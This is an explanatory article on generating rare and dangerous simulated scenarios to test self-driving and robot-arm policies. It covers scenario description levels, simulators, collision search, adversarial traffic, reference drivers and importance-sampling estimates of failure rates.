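# Generating Rare and Dangerous Simulated Scenarios to Test Driving and Robot Manipulation Policies

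## Why rare driving and manipulation cases have to be simulated

Scenario generation means creating simulated situations, usually rare or dangerous ones, to test the software that drives a car or moves a robot arm. This software, called a policy, turns the machine's observations into actions and is usually a trained neural network. In a car, the policy is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver. On a robot arm, it may be a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor actions.

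Some situations are very important for testing a driving or manipulation policy but almost never come up. For example, a car might come the wrong way down a motorway at night, in the same lane as the ego vehicle (the vehicle under test). If both travel at 110 km/h, the gap closes at 61 metres a second, so a car first detected 200 metres away leaves a little over three seconds to react. A test track can stage a slower version with a foam target, but nobody can stage the full-speed version hundreds of times while varying the rain, the glare and the curve of the road. Similarly, a robot arm might be lowering a heavy pan onto a counter when a person reaches underneath to pick up a spoon. Testing this with a real hand could injure the person, and a rubber hand does not hesitate or pull back as a person's would.

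A scenario is a starting scene together with the way its actors, objects and conditions develop over time. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) recounts the standard definition in driving research, from Ulbrich and colleagues, which requires at least two scenes and the actions, events and goals that connect them. A corner case is a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, in which a policy may fail dangerously. For example, the combination of low sun, a wet road and a white lorry may be a corner case, although each is ordinary. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to operate. A developer can exclude snow from the domain but cannot exclude wrong-way drivers.

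Developers test driving systems in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*). Simulation testing can be open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop testing, the policy receives recorded observations, and an evaluator compares its outputs with what the recorded driver or operator did. The next image is the same whether the policy brakes or accelerates. In closed-loop testing, the policy's actions change what it observes next. If a policy brakes half a second late in the wrong-way case, an open-loop test shows a small error, while a closed-loop test may show a head-on collision.

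### How many miles a road test would need

The obvious alternative to simulation is to drive until the rare cases turn up. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how long that would take. Let r be the chance of a failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles with no failure is then (1 − r)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive far enough that a vehicle failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

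(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The last step works because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r.

In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Using that rate for r gives a required distance of about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The death rate was almost the same in 2025, at an estimated 1.10, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

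The 275 million miles are enough only if no one dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles by the same statistics. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bound it, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Road testing can establish the injury rate much sooner because injuries are more common. Reported injuries ran at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

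The robotaxi operator Waymo has now nearly covered the distance, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its published rates imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse, compared with nearly 60 for human drivers on the same streets. This is strong evidence about those cars in those cities, but it was gathered after release, with passengers aboard and other people on the road, so it could not have informed the decision to release. Waymo makes that decision separately for each software release and uses the mileage as a check afterwards. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the wrong-way case above takes place.

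The rule holds only if the failure rate stays constant over the whole distance, and software changes can alter that rate. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, writing under the heading *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful because it exposes claims of great safety based on far too little driving. The contributor more sharply criticizes Kalra and Paddock for treating the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage, when no developer puts a car on the road without a good deal of earlier evidence. On this view, one should ask how much the driving adds to what the developer could already claim. This approach is more realistic, and it relies more on the earlier evidence, much of which comes from simulation.

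The same rule applies to robot arms, with trials in place of miles. Three hundred faultless trials bound the failure rate at 3/300, or about 1%. An arm with that record could still fail 20 times in a shift of 2,000 picks. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million faultless trials, which would take a single arm almost six years at one trial a minute, around the clock. The bound also applies only to conditions that occurred in the trials. If a person's hand enters the workspace once in 10,000 picks, 300 ordinary trials have a 97% chance of including no hand.

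### Describing a scenario at three levels

If waiting for rare cases is hopeless, the tester has to construct them. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, called validation by distance economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation and proposed varying the scenarios on purpose instead. They then ran into a practical conflict. The experts who look for hazards early in development need descriptions in plain language. The engineers who write technical requirements need numbers with ranges, and the test software needs one exact value for each quantity, in a format a machine can read. No single description serves all of them, so Menzel and colleagues proposed three. Here is a cut-in, in which another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, at each level:

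| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario (words) | On a straight two-lane motorway, a slower car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it. |
| Logical scenario (parameter ranges) | Ego speed 10 to 60 km/h; initial gap 5 to 50 m; other car's speed 0.5 to 1.0 times the ego speed. |
| Concrete scenario (fixed values) | Ego speed 50 km/h; initial gap 10 m; other car's speed 0.6 times the ego speed, so 30 km/h. |

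The ranges are illustrative, but *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses the same three parameters for cut-ins. In the concrete version, the cars would touch after 1.8 seconds if neither changed speed. A concrete scenario fixes what the other car does but leaves the ego vehicle to the policy, so the outcome is hypothetical until someone runs the scenario. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) makes this point about concrete scenarios for motorway driving.

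One logical scenario contains many concrete ones. Varying the ego speed in steps of 5 km/h, the gap in steps of 1 metre and the speed ratio in steps of 0.1 gives 3,036 versions of this cut-in. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) describes a longer parameter list, which includes the other car's offset within its lane, the distance at which it starts to change lanes and the distance it covers during the change. Ten values for each of those three would bring the count to about three million.

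Claims of "full coverage" therefore need checking. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) varied five parameters of pedestrian and cyclist encounters in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They report 100% coverage of the parameter space from a little over 1,000 scenarios. Their index counts each parameter separately, so it reaches 100% once every speed, angle, distance and time has appeared at least once. The five parameters together allow 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 different scenarios would cover about 7% of them. Corner cases are often combinations, and the index cannot show which combinations are missing. More usefully, they also report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical.

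The choice of parameters matters as well as their ranges. UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires a system to avoid any collision that a skilled and attentive human driver could have prevented, and sets the benchmark by simulating that driver in three types of scenario. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) compared recorded scenarios with their parameterized versions and found that parameterization significantly changed the simulated outcomes. The size of the change depended on the scenario type, the driver model and the criterion. The starting moment also varies between methods. The regulation starts a cut-in when the lane change begins, while the method with the longer parameter list starts five seconds earlier, which gives an attentive driver, or a policy, some warning. A logical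 scenario for a cut-in includes only the factors its designers judged important, so sampling from it cannot reveal a failure that depends on something they left out.

### Four kinds of simulator

Physics engines compute motion from equations and draw the scene from hand-built 3D models. CARLA does this for driving, and PyBullet, a Python interface to the Bullet physics engine, is a common choice for robot arms. Anything with a parameter is easy to vary. Chandra Shekar and Arab changed starting positions, speeds, weather, friction and the behaviour of other road users. In one of their scenarios, an oncoming vehicle drifts into the ego vehicle's lane, which is similar to the wrong-way case. In PyBullet, a tester can change an object's mass, its friction or the moment at which a simulated hand enters. These engines cannot vary anything that nobody has modelled. Their images also look synthetic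 to varying degrees, and they only approximate contact with cloth, liquids or skin.

Replay feeds a recorded drive back to the policy. The sensor data and the behaviour of the other drivers are real, which no other kind of simulator can offer, but almost nothing in the scene can be changed. The images were recorded from the original car's position, so they become wrong as soon as the policy steers elsewhere. Some replay tools drop the images and let the ego vehicle move among recorded trajectories, but the other cars still follow their old paths. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive straight through the ego vehicle. Replay can also include a wrong-way vehicle only if one appeared during the original drive.

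A third approach, 3D reconstruction, fits a model of the scene's geometry and appearance to a recording and then renders it from new viewpoints. The policy can change lanes and receive plausible images from the new position, and a tester can remove or move a car, or insert one driving the wrong way. Quality falls as the viewpoint leaves the recorded path, because the cameras never captured the far sides of objects. The original lighting and shadows are also hard to change. Reconstruction supplies only appearance, so a physics engine or a separate behaviour model has to determine how the inserted car moves or how a grasped cup slips.

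Learned world models predict future observations from past observations and actions, without hand-written physics. In principle, they can vary anything their training data and controls allow, including weather, road layout and events that a tester describes in words. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite GAIA-1, a 2023 model that generates realistic driving video from text or sensor inputs. They see early evidence that such generators could support closed-loop testing, though broader validation is still under way. Exact control is harder, because a request for a gap of 10 metres may yield 8 or 14, and the method does not guarantee that a car hidden behind a lorry will reappear. Rare events are also hard to simulate because ordinary driving data contains few examples of them, such as wrong-way vehicles.

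### Finding failures and estimating how often they happen

Testers generate scenarios to find failures that developers can study and fix, and to estimate how often the policy will fail in use. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse.

Suppose that one in 100,000 real cut-ins is as tight as the example above, and that the policy crashes in half of those. The true crash rate from this cause is then one in 200,000 cut-ins. A search program that concentrates on small gaps and large speed differences might report 500 crashes in 1,000 runs. The developer can learn from those 500 crashes, but the 50% crash rate is useless as an estimate of real risk because it reflects where the program searched.

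Suppose the tester draws 10,000 cut-ins at random from recorded traffic and simulates them. Most likely none ends in a crash. The 3/r rule then gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is valid but sixty times the true rate, and the developer has learned nothing about the tight cut-in that the policy cannot handle. The rule also does not apply to a search that finds no crashes, because it requires random draws from the conditions of real use. A thousand searched scenarios without a crash therefore do not bound the rate at 3 in 1,000.

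Exposure, meaning how often each scenario occurs, connects the two jobs. Importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur and weights the results back to their real frequency, depends on knowing it. Ordinary hazard analysis does too. Menzel and colleagues describe how engineers using ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for vehicle electronics, rate a hazard by its exposure, its possible severity and how controllable it is. A simulated crash is evidence about severity and controllability, but exposure has to come from data gathered outside the simulator. Police and road operators' records are a place to start for wrong-way driving, but someone would first have to count how often hands reach under a robot arm.

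## Searching a scenario space for collisions

Search methods treat a logical scenario as a space of concrete scenarios and look for points where the policy crashes. In all of them, the tester first picks the parameters and their ranges. A program then chooses a set of values, simulates that scenario with the policy in control, scores how close the run came to a collision, and uses the score to choose the next values, repeating these steps until it has used the allotted computation. Song and colleagues distinguish search from knowledge-based methods, in which experts derive the scenarios, and from data-driven methods, which extract them from recordings. Testers commonly use search on both single modules and complete driving systems.

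### Scoring a near miss

Nearly all runs end without a crash, so a pass or fail result would not guide the search. The program needs a score that separates a near miss from a run that passes by a wide margin.

The usual score is time-to-collision (TTC), the time left before two vehicles touch if neither changes speed or path. It equals the gap between them divided by their closing speed. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and another car cuts in 12 metres ahead at 18 m/s, the closing speed is 7 m/s and the TTC is 12/7, or about 1.7 seconds. The score for a whole run is normally its lowest TTC.

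Minimum distance, the smallest gap during the run, is the simplest alternative. Suppose the policy starts braking at 6 m/s² after half a second, when the gap has shrunk to 8.5 metres. The TTC is then at its minimum, 1.2 seconds. The gap keeps shrinking until the ego vehicle matches the other car's speed, so the minimum distance is 4.4 metres.

Both scores can be misleading. A car following 2 metres behind another at exactly the same speed has an infinite TTC, although it would crash if the car ahead braked hard. The minimum distance is small in that case, but it is just as small when a car creeps past a parked van 2 metres away. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a critical review that includes new experiments, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) list several other scores, including the braking needed to prevent the crash (2.0 m/s² at the start of this cut-in) and the time between one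 road user leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. They also point out that a policy can do well on safety scores by not moving, so a search that scores only safety may miss that failure. For a robot arm working near a person, the equivalent score might be the smallest distance between the gripper and the person's hand, and an arm that never moved would do very well on it.

### Choosing the next scenario

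Grid search tries every combination of values at fixed steps, and random search draws combinations by chance. Neither uses the score to choose the next scenario. Each added parameter multiplies the number of runs in a grid, which is how the cut-in in the previous section reached three million versions, and the grid can still miss a failure that lies between two steps. Random search scales better, but most of its runs test easy scenarios.

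Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, alters them, and carries the most dangerous ones into the next round. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the program combines two dangerous parent scenarios into a child, copying each parameter from one parent or the other. If one parent has a small gap and the other a large speed difference, the child may have both. This often helps, but it does not guarantee that the search finds the worst case.

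In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to test the planning software of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source driving system. They first studied Apollo's code to see how the planner switches between situations such as lane following, a stop sign and an emergency stop. The planner allows 80 such transitions, and they could test 30 of them. Combining those 30 with the possible movements of one other vehicle gave 712 starting scenarios. The search then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. It scored each scenario with a weighted sum of three averages: the distance to the other vehicle, the ego vehicle's distance from the lane centre, and its angle to the lane.

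In 20,635 tests the program found 520 hazardous runs, which Kim and colleagues traced by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 of the runs were collisions. In the others the car stopped for good or failed to complete its task. One cause was a lane-change rule that allowed at most 3.8 metres between lane centres. On one road the centres were 3.88 metres apart, so the car never changed lanes and missed its destination. Another cause led to crashes with stopped vehicles, which Apollo reliably detected only from about 20 metres away. The car could still have stopped in that distance, but the path optimizer kept braking below the car's full 6 m/s² for passenger comfort. Engineers can act on findings like these. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and the failures from those four disappeared.

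In a nine-hour comparison with three reduced versions, the full method found 10 distinct faults, while random search found 4 and nothing new after the third hour. Removing either the genetic algorithm or the scenarios derived from the code reduced the count to 7. Knowledge of the planner therefore seems to have helped about as much as the evolutionary search did, though with counts this small another run could rank the versions differently. The scenarios were narrow. Each had one other vehicle, which travelled at no more than 40 km/h and always in the ego vehicle's direction, so a wrong-way driver could never appear.

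When each simulation is slow, Bayesian optimization can reduce the number of runs needed. It fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far and uses it to predict the score of any untried scenario, with an uncertainty. The program next simulates a scenario that is predicted to be dangerous or whose score is very uncertain. The method struggles with dozens of parameters, because the runs are then too sparse to fit a useful model. It also usually assumes that similar scenarios get similar scores, which is often untrue of driving policies. Li and colleagues found that LMDrive, a driving policy built on a language model, merged ahead of a single car approaching 35 metres from the merge point. When they added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

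All of these methods fix the scenario's parameters before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses disturbances step by step during the run, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A disturbance might be a pedestrian's sudden acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. If a disturbance has probability p, the program receives a reward of ln p for that step, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a crash. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path to a crash has the highest total. For example, a crash that needs a single one-in-10,000 swerve scores −9.2, which is higher than the −13.8 for a crash that needs three independent one-in-100 disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren et al., 2018) demonstrated the method on a car approaching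 a pedestrian crossing.

The method's weak point is p, which the tester has to supply. If the pedestrian model overestimates how often people suddenly sprint, the crash reported as most likely will be one that hardly ever happens. The method also tends to return variations on one likely failure and can miss less likely but more serious ones.

### Road users trained to cause crashes

Another approach is to train a model to create dangerous situations. In *Learning to Collide* (2020), Ding and colleagues built scenarios from a chain of blocks, each depending on the ones before. They trained a generator to choose the blocks, rewarding it whenever the driving algorithm under test ended up in a risky situation. They reported that it found such situations more efficiently than grid search or human design. Later systems control another vehicle directly as an adversary, and some let it react to the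 ego vehicle during the run. However, the easiest way for an adversary to earn a reward for crashes is to drive straight into the ego vehicle.

STRIVE (Rempe et al., 2022) constrains the adversary with a learned model of normal traffic. The model compresses the movements of all the vehicles in a scene into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into movements. Starting from a real scene, the program adjusts the numbers until the ego vehicle crashes under its planner's control. Because the movements come from the traffic model, they tend to look like real driving. A second optimization then looks for a path that would have avoided the crash, so that the scenario is useful for improving the planner.

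*RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts STRIVE among the methods that need too much computation to generate scenarios while a policy is training. This approach also relies on a model of normal traffic, which is trained on very few crashes and may therefore treat the ways people really crash as implausible.

Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG) addresses that problem with crash footage. Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos and discarded those with poor images, too little context or unavoidable collisions, which left about 144 crash scenarios. They first trained a network on ordinary driving to place similar behaviour close together and to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. They labelled the behaviour by comparing what each driver did with what would have happened if the driver had simply carried on. They then refined the network on the crashes. To create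 a scenario, RCG uses a trajectory predictor to propose 32 paths for the adversary, keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's earlier paths, and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

They added this selection step to two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, and trained driving policies in a simulator against the resulting scenarios. The table gives averages over seven test settings.

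| Training scenarios | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Stoler and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 9.2%. In absolute terms, success rose by 3.6 points with CAT and 3.0 with SEAL, mostly because policies left the road less often. Crash rates hardly changed. Compared with training without an adversary, training against CAT's aggressive adversaries cut crashes by more than 10 points, but the policies left the road almost 10 points more often, so overall success barely changed.

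RCG's scenarios were also easier. Across the tested policies, the success rate was 39.2% in the CAT scenarios with RCG and 32.1% in those without. Ranking generators by the number of crashes they cause would therefore put RCG below CAT, even though RCG produced better training. However, all of these policies drove poorly. The best completed only 55.5% of unmodified ordinary scenarios, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much RCG would help a mature system.

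### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The main objection to search is that it finds absurd or unavoidable crashes. If a simulated car can teleport, or swerve into the ego vehicle from a metre away, a search will soon produce crashes that way, and these provide no information about the policy.

Li and colleagues compiled counts of simulated crashes in which other vehicles were at fault. When one generator placed cars at random and drove them at constant speed, the other cars were at fault in all 1,109 crashes. AV-Fuzzer, whose other vehicles react to the ego vehicle, produced 192 crashes, and a manual analysis blamed the other vehicles for 151 of them. DriveFuzz, which gives other vehicles fixed paths, produced 31 crashes, of which 10 were the other vehicles' fault. Different groups made these counts, so they do not rank the tools fairly, but they do show that the raw number of crashes is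 a poor measure of a search method. Duplicates inflate that number further. DoppelTest produced 52 crashes in 330 scenarios, but only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle drove.

One way to keep scenarios plausible is to limit how the other car behaves. The tester can cap its acceleration, make it obey traffic rules or, as in STRIVE, keep its behavior close to recorded traffic. DoppelTest has the system under test drive every car and starts them all from a standstill. But tight limits also exclude real dangers. Stoler and colleagues chose not to penalize adversaries for leaving the road, because vehicles in real crashes often do.

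The other reply is to test whether the crash was avoidable, which is different from asking who was to blame. Li and colleagues argue that a test should not count a crash as the ego vehicle's failure if another car caused it by running a stop sign. That is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but as a rule for choosing tests it would exclude the wrong-way driver, whom a good policy should still try to avoid. Asking whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash keeps that case in the test set.

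In the cut-in above, suppose the other car holds its speed and the ego driver reacts after t seconds, then brakes evenly. The gap shrinks by 7t metres during the reaction. To avoid contact, the driver must lose the 7 m/s speed difference within what remains, which takes a deceleration of:

a = 7² / (2 × (12 − 7t))

| Reaction time | Gap left when braking starts | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8.5 m | 2.9 m/s² |
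| 1.0 s | 5.0 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 1.5 m | 16.3 m/s² |

An ordinary car can brake at roughly 8 m/s² on a dry road. Avoiding a crash in this cut-in takes only firm braking if the driver reacts within half a second, but about twice what the car can deliver if the driver takes 1.5 seconds. Beyond a reaction time of about 1.3 seconds, braking can no longer prevent the crash, so whether a crash here counts against the policy depends on the reaction time of the driver the tester compares it to.

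Unavoidable scenarios can still be used to test whether a policy reduces the speed of a collision. A policy that reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s² still hits the other car, but at a relative speed of 5 m/s instead of 7 m/s. *The ConScenD Dataset* notes that testing under UN Regulation 157 must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

### Choosing the reference driver

UN Regulation 157 (2021) makes this comparison part of vehicle approval by using a simulated skilled and attentive driver. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, it was the first regulation to cover a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a trip. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics* (2023) describes two of the regulation's simpler checks: a minimum following distance that depends on speed and a TTC threshold for cut-ins.

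A driver model that only reacts to emergencies leaves out much of what good drivers do. *A Diversity Analysis* also covers the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently early to avoid braking hard later. In the cut-in, such a driver might slow down as the other car drifts towards the lane line, leaving a gap of more than 12 metres when it crosses. The model sets a higher standard because a crash that looks unavoidable once the other car has moved over may have been easy to prevent two seconds earlier.

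Simulating a single driver also produces only a yes-or-no result, although attentive people react at different speeds. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* therefore assigns each scenario a collision probability. For example, if 80% of attentive drivers would respond to the cut-in within 1.3 seconds, the collision probability would be about 20%. Someone still has to decide what probability counts as preventable, but the method makes that decision explicit.

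One of Waymo's own reference drivers is NIEON (Waymo, 2022), a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. This makes it a stricter benchmark than a typical driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. According to The Robot Report, NIEON's response time is measured from the moment something surprises the driver and depends on how the situation develops. A fixed response time would make the simulated driver too quick in slow-developing conflicts, where people often fail to see the urgency.

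Waymo has compared its system with NIEON in reconstructed fatal collisions. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes staying out of a conflict from responding once one has begun, and measures only the response. Kusano et al. (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe a wider set of simulated tests in which the car has to respond to conflicts. They argue that this collection, informed by over ten years of road testing, has converged on a representative set for each operational design domain.

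NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts. Its successor, ReD (short for Reference Driver), also models which evasive manoeuvre the driver picks and whether the driver would have avoided the conflict earlier. Waymo (2026) announced it alongside a paper in *Nature Communications*, written with researchers at TU Delft. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe what appears to be the same model. It works in a repeating cycle:

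1. The simulated driver sees only how large the other vehicle looks and how fast it is growing in view. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, which delays the response to distant hazards.
2. The model generates many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that follow the rules of the road, but it drops this assumption once the other vehicle breaks them.
3. Surprise builds up as the current plan fits the situation less and less well. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan.
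4. The model compares a limited number of plans and picks the best by a combined measure that includes avoiding a crash, staying in lane and not braking harshly. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

The model therefore produces the reaction time, which can differ between scenarios. Schumann and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand to match human behaviour when a lead vehicle brakes hard and when an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane. They report that, with the same settings, the model also closely reproduced human behaviour in a third situation, where a car fails to give way at an intersection.

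That is good evidence that the model generalizes to some extent, but none of the three situations is a cut-in by a car travelling in the same direction. Schumann and colleagues also programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario. They consider a general version feasible but did not build one. Waymo suggests that ReD could run automatically on thousands of scenarios, but someone would first have to supply the norms for each new type of scenario. A company also has an obvious conflict of interest when it helps define the driver its own cars must beat. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academic groups can at least check the model against other human data.

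### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

A crash test also has to be hard enough. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same speed. If one is more than 10 metres closer to the merge point, the cars miss each other even when the ego vehicle ignores the other car, so a pass doesn't show that it can avoid a collision. Li and colleagues suggest using only tests that the ego vehicle would fail if it kept its speed. The cut-in qualifies because an ego vehicle that doesn't react hits the other car after 1.7 seconds.

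For simple conflicts, the car's own performance determines the hardest test it can pass. Suppose the ego vehicle needs 3 seconds to reach a merge point, and traffic on the main road travels at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle can safely go first only if the nearest approaching car is at least 45 metres away, and it also needs room to brake behind any car ahead. A policy that handles the 45-metre case should also handle 60 metres. Much of critical-scenario testing concentrates on the hardest cases because it assumes that a policy that passes them will also pass easier ones.

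Li and colleagues checked the assumption on eight open driving systems and found that five sometimes passed a hard test but failed an easier version of it. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenario types. All four end-to-end neural policies had this problem, compared with one of the four modular systems. These are research and open-source systems, so the rates may not carry over to commercial robotaxis. But the results suggest that a search should run some of its tests on scenarios that look easy, especially when the policy is a neural network.

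Restarting a scenario partway through can also change the result. In one test, the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot accelerated through an intersection ahead of an approaching car and stopped safely behind another. Li and colleagues then restarted the scenario from a later point, with both cars at the positions and speeds they had reached by then in the first run. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently, and the approaching car hit its car.

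## Estimating how often a policy fails from simulated rare events

The list of failures a search finds depends on which scenarios the search tried. Converting that list into a failure rate requires knowing how often each scenario occurs on real roads and how likely the search was to try it. Evolutionary search provides neither number, and the second is very hard to recover afterwards because a scenario's chance of appearing in round 30 depends on which scenarios survived the previous 29 rounds. Hand-written test scenarios have a similar problem. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator for safety testing, points out that they don't follow the frequencies of natural driving, so a crash rate measured in them is unreliable.

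Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous scenarios, but it draws them from a distribution whose probabilities the tester knows.

### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the policy fails in it and 0 if not. The failure rate is:

μ = Σ p(x) f(x)

Plain sampling (often called Monte Carlo sampling) draws scenarios from p and reports the fraction that fail. Importance sampling draws them from another distribution q, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the sum unchanged:

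μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

This is now an average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it from N runs:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w cancels the oversampling. If q makes a scenario 1,000 times more common than it really is, a failure in that scenario counts for one-thousandth as much. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q gives some chance to every real scenario in which the policy can fail.

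Suppose a policy's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. With plain sampling, the relative standard error (the typical error as a fraction of the true rate) is about 1/√(Nμ), where N is the number of runs and μ is the failure rate. Reducing this error to 10% requires an expected 100 failures, which takes 10 million runs.

Suppose a proposal draws half its runs from failures, in proportion to their real frequencies, and the other half from non-failures. For a failure, q(x) = 0.5 × p(x)/μ, so the weight p(x)/q(x) is 2μ, or 0.00002. The estimate is 0.00002 times the share of runs that fail. Its relative standard error is 1/√N, or 10% after 100 runs. If 53 of the 100 runs fail, the estimate is 1.06 in 100,000.

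A proposal that drew only failures, in proportion to their original probabilities, would be even better. Every run would have a weight of exactly μ, so one run would be enough to find μ. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls this zero-variance proposal optimal. Nobody can build it without already knowing μ and all the failures, but a program can learn an approximation.

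### Learning a proposal

The cross-entropy method starts with a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves over the gap and speed difference in a cut-in. It simulates perhaps 1,000 scenarios drawn from the current curve, keeps the most dangerous tenth and refits the curve to them, using the weights so that more likely scenarios count more. After several rounds, many of the draws are failures. The method then stops adjusting the curve and draws a fresh sample from it to estimate the failure rate.

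Subset simulation does not need an explicit q. It splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose a tenth of cut-ins have a minimum time-to-collision below 4 seconds, a tenth of those fall below 3 seconds, and so on through five levels, with a crash as the last. The crash rate is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and each level needs only about a thousand runs. To reach the next level, the program makes small random changes to the scenarios that reached the current one, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the results consistent with p. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, describes a version of this method that learns p from recorded traffic. Practitioners consulted for the review said they already use similar techniques.

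*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used a related splitting method to collect failures, then trained a neural network on them to serve as the proposal. For rare events, the variance of the resulting estimate was about 100 times smaller than with plain sampling that used as many runs as both stages combined.

Another option is to train a model that predicts whether the policy will fail. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) draws scenarios from p and simulates each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. A scenario with a 1% predicted chance of failure still has a 10% chance of being simulated, which gives some protection when the predictor is wrong.

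### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to train a proposal distribution for the traffic around the ego vehicle. They first built p, a model of normal traffic, from large sets of driving recordings made in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, p gives each surrounding car a probability for each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. The proposal uses the same probabilities except at a few critical moments, when a neural network raises or lowers the probability that one selected car makes a dangerous move. Both probabilities are available, so the program can compute the weight.

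Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in traffic affects whether there will be a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical states from the training data. A state is uncritical if no action by the surrounding cars would change the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They identified these states with a deliberately cautious estimate of the crash risk, then joined the remaining states so that the training signal from a crash went directly to the moments that led to it. On 400 metres of two-lane highway, this removed 95.7% of whole runs and 99.78% of time steps. In a separate experiment, they trained a network to cause as many crashes as possible, and it learned only when they removed the uncritical states.

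The reward is zero for a run without a crash, and negative for a run with one, in proportion to the weights. The network reduces this penalty by making the most likely crashes frequent, because a crash that q makes common has a small weight. It could also avoid the penalty by never producing a crash that is hard to evaluate. When the network collected its own training data, the estimates were too low. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging policy, under which the selected car made its dangerous move with a probability of 1%.

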